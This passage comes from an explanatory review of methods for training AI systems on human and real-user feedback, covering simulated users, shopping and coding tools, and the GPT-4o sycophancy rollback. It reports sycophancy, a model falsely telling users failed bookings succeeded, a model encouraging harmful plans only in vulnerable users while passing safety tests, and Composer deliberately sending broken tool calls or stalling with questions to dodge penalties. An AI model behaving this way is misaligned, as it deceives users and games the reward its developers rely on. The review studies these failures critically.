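ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in that format, and C(f) is the effort it takes. V_f measures how far the robot's predictions still differ from the person's feedback after it has learned from that format, so a lower number is better. The last term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used: t counts the rounds of questions, n_f counts the responses received in that format, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

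Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, with an effort of 1 and a remaining difference of 0.5. They provide corrections only 60% of the time, with an effort of 3 and a remaining difference of 0.1. Leaving out the bonus, yes-or-no questions score 0.9/(1 × 0.5) = 1.8 and corrections score 0.6/(3 × 0.1) = 2.0. The robot should therefore ask for a correction, even though it takes more effort and the person is less likely to provide one.

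The feedback format also determines what the robot can learn. Anand and Saisubramanian treat breaking a vase on carpet as a mild problem, with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor as a severe problem, with a penalty of 10. If the person only says no, the robot records both as severe. It learns the difference only if the person also says how bad the damage is.

In four simulated tasks, the method caused no more harm than the alternatives. Corrections alone also worked well with relatively few questions, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. The benefit of combining two feedback formats depended on the formats and their order, which is a reason to let the robot choose the format as it learns.

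Avoiding damage also made the robot less efficient. In the vase task, the robot lost an average of 63 points reaching the goal, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the vases and about 54 for one that knew all the penalties from the start. In the outdoor navigation task, the corresponding figures were 49, 36 and 51. The robot may therefore have become too cautious around vases, although this depends on how much a broken vase matters to its owner.

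No users took part. The method assumes that whenever a person gives feedback, it is immediate and accurate, but the takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study were clumsy. The method also requires knowing beforehand how likely the person is to respond in each format and how much effort each format takes.

### Asking for reasons

Asking an operator why they steered a gripper away from a mug would show whether the problem was the table edge, the hot tea or the mug's owner. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a system that uses reasons to get more from each piece of feedback. A person watches the system's behaviour at intervals during training, marks a bad stretch and says which feature, action or rule made it bad.

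In one test, the original reward for a simulated car had no penalty for changing lanes, and the user objected to more than two lane changes in five steps. The explanation identified the car's sideways position as the important feature. ITERS kept that feature fixed and randomised the others to create many similar examples. A neural network was trained on these examples to predict how often the user would mark a stretch of driving, and the next round of training used its predictions to penalise behaviour the user was likely to mark. The process repeats until the user is satisfied.

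If the stated reason is incomplete, however, this procedure also multiplies the error. ITERS would randomise everything except the car's position, and so teach the car to avoid frequent lane changes even near a pedestrian. The hand-written penalties in the driving audit have the same problem. Gajcin and colleagues report that the method corrected faulty rewards in three simulated environments, but a program supplied the feedback and the reasons, so they were always correct.

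Free comments let people raise problems that nobody had anticipated. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, turn such comments into measures of an agent's behaviour. One comment, for example, was "If you find that the button is disabled, don't click it again". Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model divides each comment into separate points, connects each one to what the agent did, and marks it as praise or criticism.
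2. Another model groups similar points into a measure, with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
3. A model judge rates each run of the agent as good, bad or not applicable on every measure.
4. The system compares these ratings with the original comments and searches for a small set of measures that covers as many of them as possible.

The best sets covered 60% of the points people had made about agents in social conversations and 88% of those about agents that browse the web. They included problems missing from experts' earlier lists, such as inefficient searches. People checked samples of the results from every step except grouping and considered at least 83% fully correct for every type of agent.

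To test whether the measures could improve an agent, Zhu and colleagues used Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player has to change the rules to win. In each of three rounds, they commented on 18 runs, and two of the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its scores on the resulting measures. The agent's success rate rose from 33% to 53%, although they had based the changes on only 6 of the 40 tasks. Commenting took less than five minutes per run, or under an hour and a half per round.

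This gain partly reflects the skill of the two people who rewrote the instructions. They might have achieved much of it by reading the comments themselves, and Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches. The web browsing results are easier to attribute to the measures, because the system used them to select the top 10% of runs as training data. Success rose from 35% to 40%, while selecting runs only by whether they seemed to achieve the goal produced no significant improvement.

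Most of the comments came from five of the researchers, who read each run step by step but weren't the users. Zhu and colleagues also had comments from end users on 197 runs of an agent that collaborates with people, but they used these only to evaluate that agent. The training results therefore don't show how well an agent would learn from its own users' complaints.

### When a program plays the person

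The methods supply different pieces of missing context and make different demands on people.

| Feedback | Context it supplies | What a real person would have to do | Who gave it during training | Who tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement after the outcome | The outcome | Judge again later | A language model | 200 people in an invented shop |
| Effect on later turns | The rest of the interaction, and needs that questions bring out | Answer the assistant's questions | A language model | 201 people writing short documents |
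| Well-chosen comparisons | The user's needs, as weights on known features | Make about 15 choices | The users | The same users, 27 in all |
| Chosen situations and formats | Which side effects matter, and where | Approve, correct, rank or demonstrate | A program | Nobody; simulated tasks only |
| Reasons for marking bad behaviour | Which part of the situation matters | Mark a stretch and explain it | A program | Nobody; simulated tasks only |
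| Open comments | What went wrong during the run, and why | Spend up to five minutes per run | The researchers | Nobody; benchmark tasks only |

There are good reasons to use simulated people. Training on judgements made after real outcomes would mean letting thousands of customers buy the wrong television, and researchers could not ask a real writer to continue the same conversation from several alternative replies. With a simulated user, researchers can also change one piece of information at a time, which allowed Liang and colleagues to attribute the fall in utility to the timing of the judgement.

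But the researchers had given their simulated people the context that real feedback lacks. The simulated shopper had a written requirement, the simulated writer had a finished article to aim for, and the simulated robot supervisor knew the true penalty for every broken vase. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about what a system learns once feedback contains this information than about how to get the information from people, who may not know what they want until they see it.

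A fixed goal also leaves out some of the help a good assistant can give. A customer who insists on 8K resolution may not know that hardly any films are available in it, and an honest assistant could save her money by saying so. In the simulated shop, a customer who took this advice and bought a cheaper television without 8K resolution would score −1, the same as a customer the chatbot had deceived.

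## Products and models that learn from their own users

Real users already have much of the context that researchers had to write into simulated users. They also react to an assistant's replies without being paid, because they are trying to get something done. Researchers have trained models on records of these reactions, and some companies now use such reactions to update live products.

### Complaints and habits as training data

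In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and another 27% retried the same request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

Their method, RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), uses these records in two ways. If a user complained, the model rewrites its reply in light of the complaint, and RLHI pairs the rewrite with the original, marking the rewrite as preferred. If the user made no comment, a language model summarises the person's earlier conversations as a persona, noting for example that they like statistics. The model being trained then writes 64 replies, and a reward model given the persona picks the best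 and the worst. In both cases, training uses DPO with the persona attached to the prompt, so different users can get different replies.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. Another language model, o3, then compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones and estimated which the user would have preferred. Two baselines used similar procedures without the information about the user.

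| How Llama was trained | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% |
| Rewriting replies without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewriting replies in light of the complaint | 52.0% |
| Choosing among replies by general quality | 47.9% |
| Choosing among replies with the user's persona | 51.3% |

Learning from users' complaints helped, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the procedure. Rewriting raised the win rate by 19.5 points, about 14 of which the model gained without seeing the complaints. Information about the user made a larger difference to personalisation, which o3 judged separately. When the models also had a persona to work from while answering, the version that learned from complaints won 62.5% of the personalisation comparisons, compared with 54.6% for the version that didn't.

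In another comparison, training on users' complaints improved results by 23.4 points when Jin and colleagues filtered the data, but by only 2.5 points when they didn't. The filter removed low-quality examples and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. An outside judgement of quality therefore determined which users' wishes the model learned from.

The researchers wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies between them. Many complaints therefore refer to answers that are no longer in the data. A user who asked for more detail may have received three sentences from ChatGPT, while Llama's replacement might be a page long. Ten people compared replies and preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time, but they were judging other people's conversations, as hired raters do. Jin and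 colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that learns continually from reactions to its own replies.

### Telling careful users from careless ones

A company can test a hired rater by repeating questions, but it can't easily make a customer judge the same reply twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. They suggest taking the two replies from models of unequal quality. If most people prefer model A, somebody who picks it only half the time may be clicking at random. Their formula is

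P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the share of comparisons that A wins among attentive people, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1.

Suppose attentive people choose A with probability μ = 0.74. In 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would choose it about 37 times, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, without reading the prompts or replies. The company then trains only on the more attentive users' choices. The company needs an independent estimate of μ, because a user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6 or mostly careless if μ is 1.

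Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices between two replies, then trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. Across four tests, a model trained on everyone's choices beat the untrained one 58% to 67% of the time. Filtering out the less attentive users raised these win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering did not change the win rate when both replies came from the same model, so a company using this method has to show users some replies that it expects to be worse.

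A careful user with unusual needs can look careless under this formula. Jin and colleagues estimated that 50% of a sample of WildChat users preferred expansive replies and 36% preferred concise ones. If the better model writes at length, somebody who wants short answers might choose it only half the time. The formula would give her an attentiveness of zero, and the company would discard her choices. If she nearly always chose the other model, the formula couldn't represent her, because η cannot be negative. The simulation could not reveal this problem, because it used a single reward model to set the preferences of every attentive user. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by subject, which would help if people's needs differ by subject but not if they differ within one.

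### Purchases and comments in an online shop

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines what customers said in their comments with what they bought. Its system, LOFA, learns from the logs of Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com.

LOFA starts with about 6,300 conversations that ended in a purchase. The model ranks the products that the shop's search tool found, and its reward depends on where it ranks the one the customer bought. If that product is in position k, the reward is 1/log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. If it is outside the top ten, the reward is 0.

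The comments then supply more detailed corrections. A language model reads each customer's next message, classifies the problem and explains it. Most of the roughly 8,200 examples contained a requirement the assistant could have inferred from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense. LOFA shows the comment and the explanation to only one of two copies of the assistant. The other copy writes a reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the first copy's. It thus learns to anticipate the customer's comment.

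| Version of the model (Qwen3-8B) | Ranked the purchased product first | Ranked it in the top ten | Reply resolved the customer's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Comments only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then comments | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mainly improved the rankings, and comments mainly improved the replies. Training a model simply to imitate good replies from the logs worked much less well. That model resolved 40.6% of problems, fewer than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the logs contained no reasoning for the model to imitate.

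They tested LOFA on other logs from the same shop, so no customer received its recommendations. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether each new reply resolved the problem. In one published example, a customer wanted clothes that could arrive the same day. The original assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day, including two from the brands NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY. LOFA recommended sets from the same two brands and said they were available for 30-minute delivery. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the problem as resolved, although nothing in the example shows that the delivery claim was true.

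A purchase has a similar weakness as feedback, because customers pay before they use the product, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment. LOFA's reward doesn't depend on whether the customer kept the product, although a shop could add that information once the return period ends.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models with a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations.

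Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare its results with the old version's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for it. The company weighed these few people's impressions against the good test results and chose to release the update.

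The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably contributed. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover what would have happened if the company had removed only the thumbs signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the combination may have mattered more than any one of them.

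The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they measured some of the same things that training had rewarded. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on these measures even if its advice has not improved. The testers' unease was less precise, but they were comparing the model with a standard of good behaviour.

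OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the measurements are good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Both statements appeared within days of the rollback, so they don't show whether the planned changes worked.

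### Why users reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophancy extended beyond one update. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only cases in which the forum had decided that the user behaved badly, but the models endorsed the user's actions in 51% of them.

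The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds.

| Effect of the sycophantic model in the real-conflict experiment | Difference on a 7-point scale |
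|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.61 |

People thus gave higher ratings to the model that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Reinforcement learning can amplify even a half-point lead. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could still reward sycophancy if satisfaction were measured by whether people came back, because participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

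Presenting the reply differently didn't remove the effect on people's judgement. Using a neutral tone instead of a warm one made no significant difference. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair.

The participants had more context than any rater, since they had lived through the conflict. But they had only one side of it, and so did the model. The other person might have remembered an insult that the participant left out. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which could be one reason those replies made people less willing to apologise.

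The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. It compared approval only with disapproval, because participants tended to read attempts at a neutral reply as support. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody could establish who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. A person who has just had a painful argument may also have good reasons to want comfort, and a company that ignored this would be substituting its own view of what she needs for hers. Still, the finding casts doubt on whether a user's approval shows that a reply has served her well.

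### When a model learns whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if a company trained a model directly on users' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new conversations and ratings with the updated model after each round. Their algorithm, based on KTO, can learn from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt.

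In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Lang and colleagues analysed the same problem with silent installation logs, but here the person who sees too little is the user, who knows where she wants to go but not what happened to her booking.

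Another setting involved people who were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues recognised that most real people wouldn't react this way, so they also tested a mix in which only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice.

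Personalisation can help people whose needs a majority vote would ignore, but here it allowed the model to give harmful replies only to the users who would reward them. A description of the user helps her only if the reward also measures whether the reply was good for her.

The behaviour would be hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

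The experiment shows that training can produce this behavior, but it doesn't measure how often real products behave this way. Williams and colleagues wrote cues into the susceptible users' descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real signs of vulnerability may be less obvious. The researchers also trained until the ratings stopped rising. In another of their settings, which they describe as unrealistic, users who took a harmful action always enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.

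### Learning from the code people keep

Users can check a reply more easily in programming, because they can run the code. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a tool at Tencent that suggests code as a programmer types. When the tool makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Echo treats the code in the gap at that point as the answer the tool should have given. One language model trims this code to a reasonable length, and another removes invalid code, passwords and personal information.

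The product had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, and each made an average of 273 requests a day. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of their code that the tool wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among outside users, acceptance was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the one trained by Echo. These are company figures. The share of code rose much less than the acceptance rate, so the tool may also have become more selective or made shorter suggestions.

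The final code contains a lot more information than a thumbs-up, but it isn't always right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer may leave a quick workaround in place. She may also accept a faulty suggestion without reading it carefully. Echo would then treat the tool's own mistake as the correct answer.

The code editor Cursor updates its model much more often. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on reactions from people who are using it. Each cycle takes about five hours:

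1. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model to make well-received behaviour more likely.
3. It runs automated tests to check that the new version isn't noticeably worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy.

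In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a reply fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster replies might account for some of the fall in complaints, so the code may not have improved by that much.

### Two loopholes in Cursor's reward

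Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. One involved the instructions it sends to read files or run commands, which must follow a particular format. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the format was wrong, so Composer learned to send broken instructions deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken instruction counts for nothing because the example is discarded. Each penalised failure makes a genuine attempt less likely next time, so broken instructions become relatively more likely even though they earn no reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken instructions as failures. Each one then scores −1, which is worse than the expected score of any attempt with some chance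 of success.

The second loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began asking questions to put off risky edits. Some of these questions were useful, since a good assistant checks ambiguous requests. But nothing in the reward eventually made another question worse than an edit, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward until the share stabilised, though Jackson and colleagues don't explain exactly what it changed.

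Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation. In a simulation, a hack just raises the score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each hack helps reveal a flaw in the reward. This is plausible for a coding tool, where a broken instruction leaves the user with nothing. But Cursor found the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it had to know that a falling rate was a bad sign. A similar warning sign is much harder to choose for advice about a quarrel.

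### What users don't know yet

These systems collect different signals, but most of the signals arrive before the user knows how things will turn out.

| Signal | When the user gives it | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Just after reading the reply | Whether the advice was sound |
| Follow-up message | At the next turn | Mistakes the user hasn't noticed |
| Purchase | Before the product arrives | Whether it suits the customer |
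| Code left in place | When the programmer moves on | Bugs, security flaws and later costs |

Follow-up messages are good evidence about what the user wanted, but weaker evidence about whether the answer is true. A user who asks for a shorter answer, for example, is usually the best judge of whether the new one is short enough. Feedback from users therefore works best when they can see what matters at the time, such as format, tone or whether code runs.

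Waiting to collect feedback helps with the rest, as it did when the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study first learned what they had bought. Jackson and colleagues expect later feedback to become more common as coding systems work for hours without supervision, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Users will also give feedback less often. Dong and colleagues point out that when a task lasts days or weeks, it is harder to tell which of the tool's suggestions led to the result.

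### Who is heard

Most people who use a product give no feedback on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on Love reactions, which people can add to its chatbot's replies by pressing and holding them. Meta used a million training examples and labeled every reply without a reaction as zero. Love reactions were common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonds with the chatbot, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

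Training on such data can favour replies that prompt reactions over replies that help more people. Suppose a plain answer satisfies 90% of users, and 1% of those satisfied users react to it. A warm answer satisfies 60%, and 5% of those react. The plain answer gets a reaction 0.9% of the time and the warm one 3%, so the reward model will score the warm one higher. Meta also used separate reward models for helpfulness, trained on experts' comparisons, and for safety. These can offset the bias if the company gives them enough weight.

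Votes on public websites show a similar tendency. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with other answers to the same questions. Votes were more strongly associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression than with explicit reasoning. The researchers treat votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of preference.

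A company learns even less from users who leave. In the earlier example with two answers, 60% of users valued A at 1 and the other 40% valued it at 0. If the assistant always gave A and the second group stopped using it, average satisfaction among its users would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. The company would see better ratings, and its next round of training data would contain no feedback from people who needed B.

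Developers can record some departures. LOFA can treat a conversation that ends without a purchase as a rejection, but it discards the conversation if a language model classifies it as a change of subject or an abandoned task. These classifications are guesses. Asking a sample of former customers why they left would give more reliable information, but it would cost the company money and bring back some of the effort that learning from users was meant to save.

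Williams and colleagues point out that users who give feedback could deliberately reward harmful behaviour to encourage it. Hired raters can do this too, but their employer can check their work and stop using it.

### Consent and privacy

Someone who presses a thumbs-down button knows that she is sending the company a message, but a programmer who deletes a suggested line may not realise that the company can train on the deletion. As a system relies more on ordinary behaviour for feedback, its users have less to do but can more easily overlook what they are contributing.

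Removing names and other identifying details reduces the risk. Zhang and colleagues anonymised their shopping logs, and Dong and colleagues say that learning from live sessions requires rigorous removal of private information. But context is the reason for using this data. A persona that notes a user's high blood pressure helps answer her question about coffee, but it also contains medical information that she may not want a company to keep. LOFA's model similarly uses a profile of each customer's recent preferences and past shopping.

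Conversations and code can also contain other people's private information. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend describes that friend, who hasn't agreed to let a model learn from the conversation. A programmer's final code may reveal how her employer's systems work. Dong and colleagues describe this unpublished expert knowledge as a commercial advantage for whoever captures it. A firm might reasonably object if its coding tool learned its internal methods and suggested them to a competitor.

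Under OpenAI's plan to let interested users test new versions early, users would at least choose to take part. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably use it more and like it better than most users do, so their feedback would be less representative. A company could recruit and pay a more varied group, with clear limits on what it collects. The feedback would then come from people who have real needs and have given informed consent, but there would be much less of it.

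### Faults that only live use reveals

The best argument for learning from real users is that developers can't anticipate everything people will do with a product. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its automated evaluations missed the sycophancy, which full-scale use exposed within days. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

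However, users had also tried the new GPT-4o in the A/B tests, and their approval was one reason the company released it. After the release, its staff looked at users' reactions alongside other signs and asked whether the model was behaving as it should. The same kind of feedback had probably made the model worse when used as a reward, but it was useful as evidence for people to interpret. Using it as evidence also allows a company to give weight to a few serious complaints even when most ratings are good, as they would be if a model mistreated only 2% of its users.

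This kind of review takes time. OpenAI needed about two days of full-scale use to recognise the problem, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to a statement from the same week. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a company could release nine more versions in two days, each trained on reactions to the one before. Automated tests could stop a bad version only if somebody had already thought to test for that fault.
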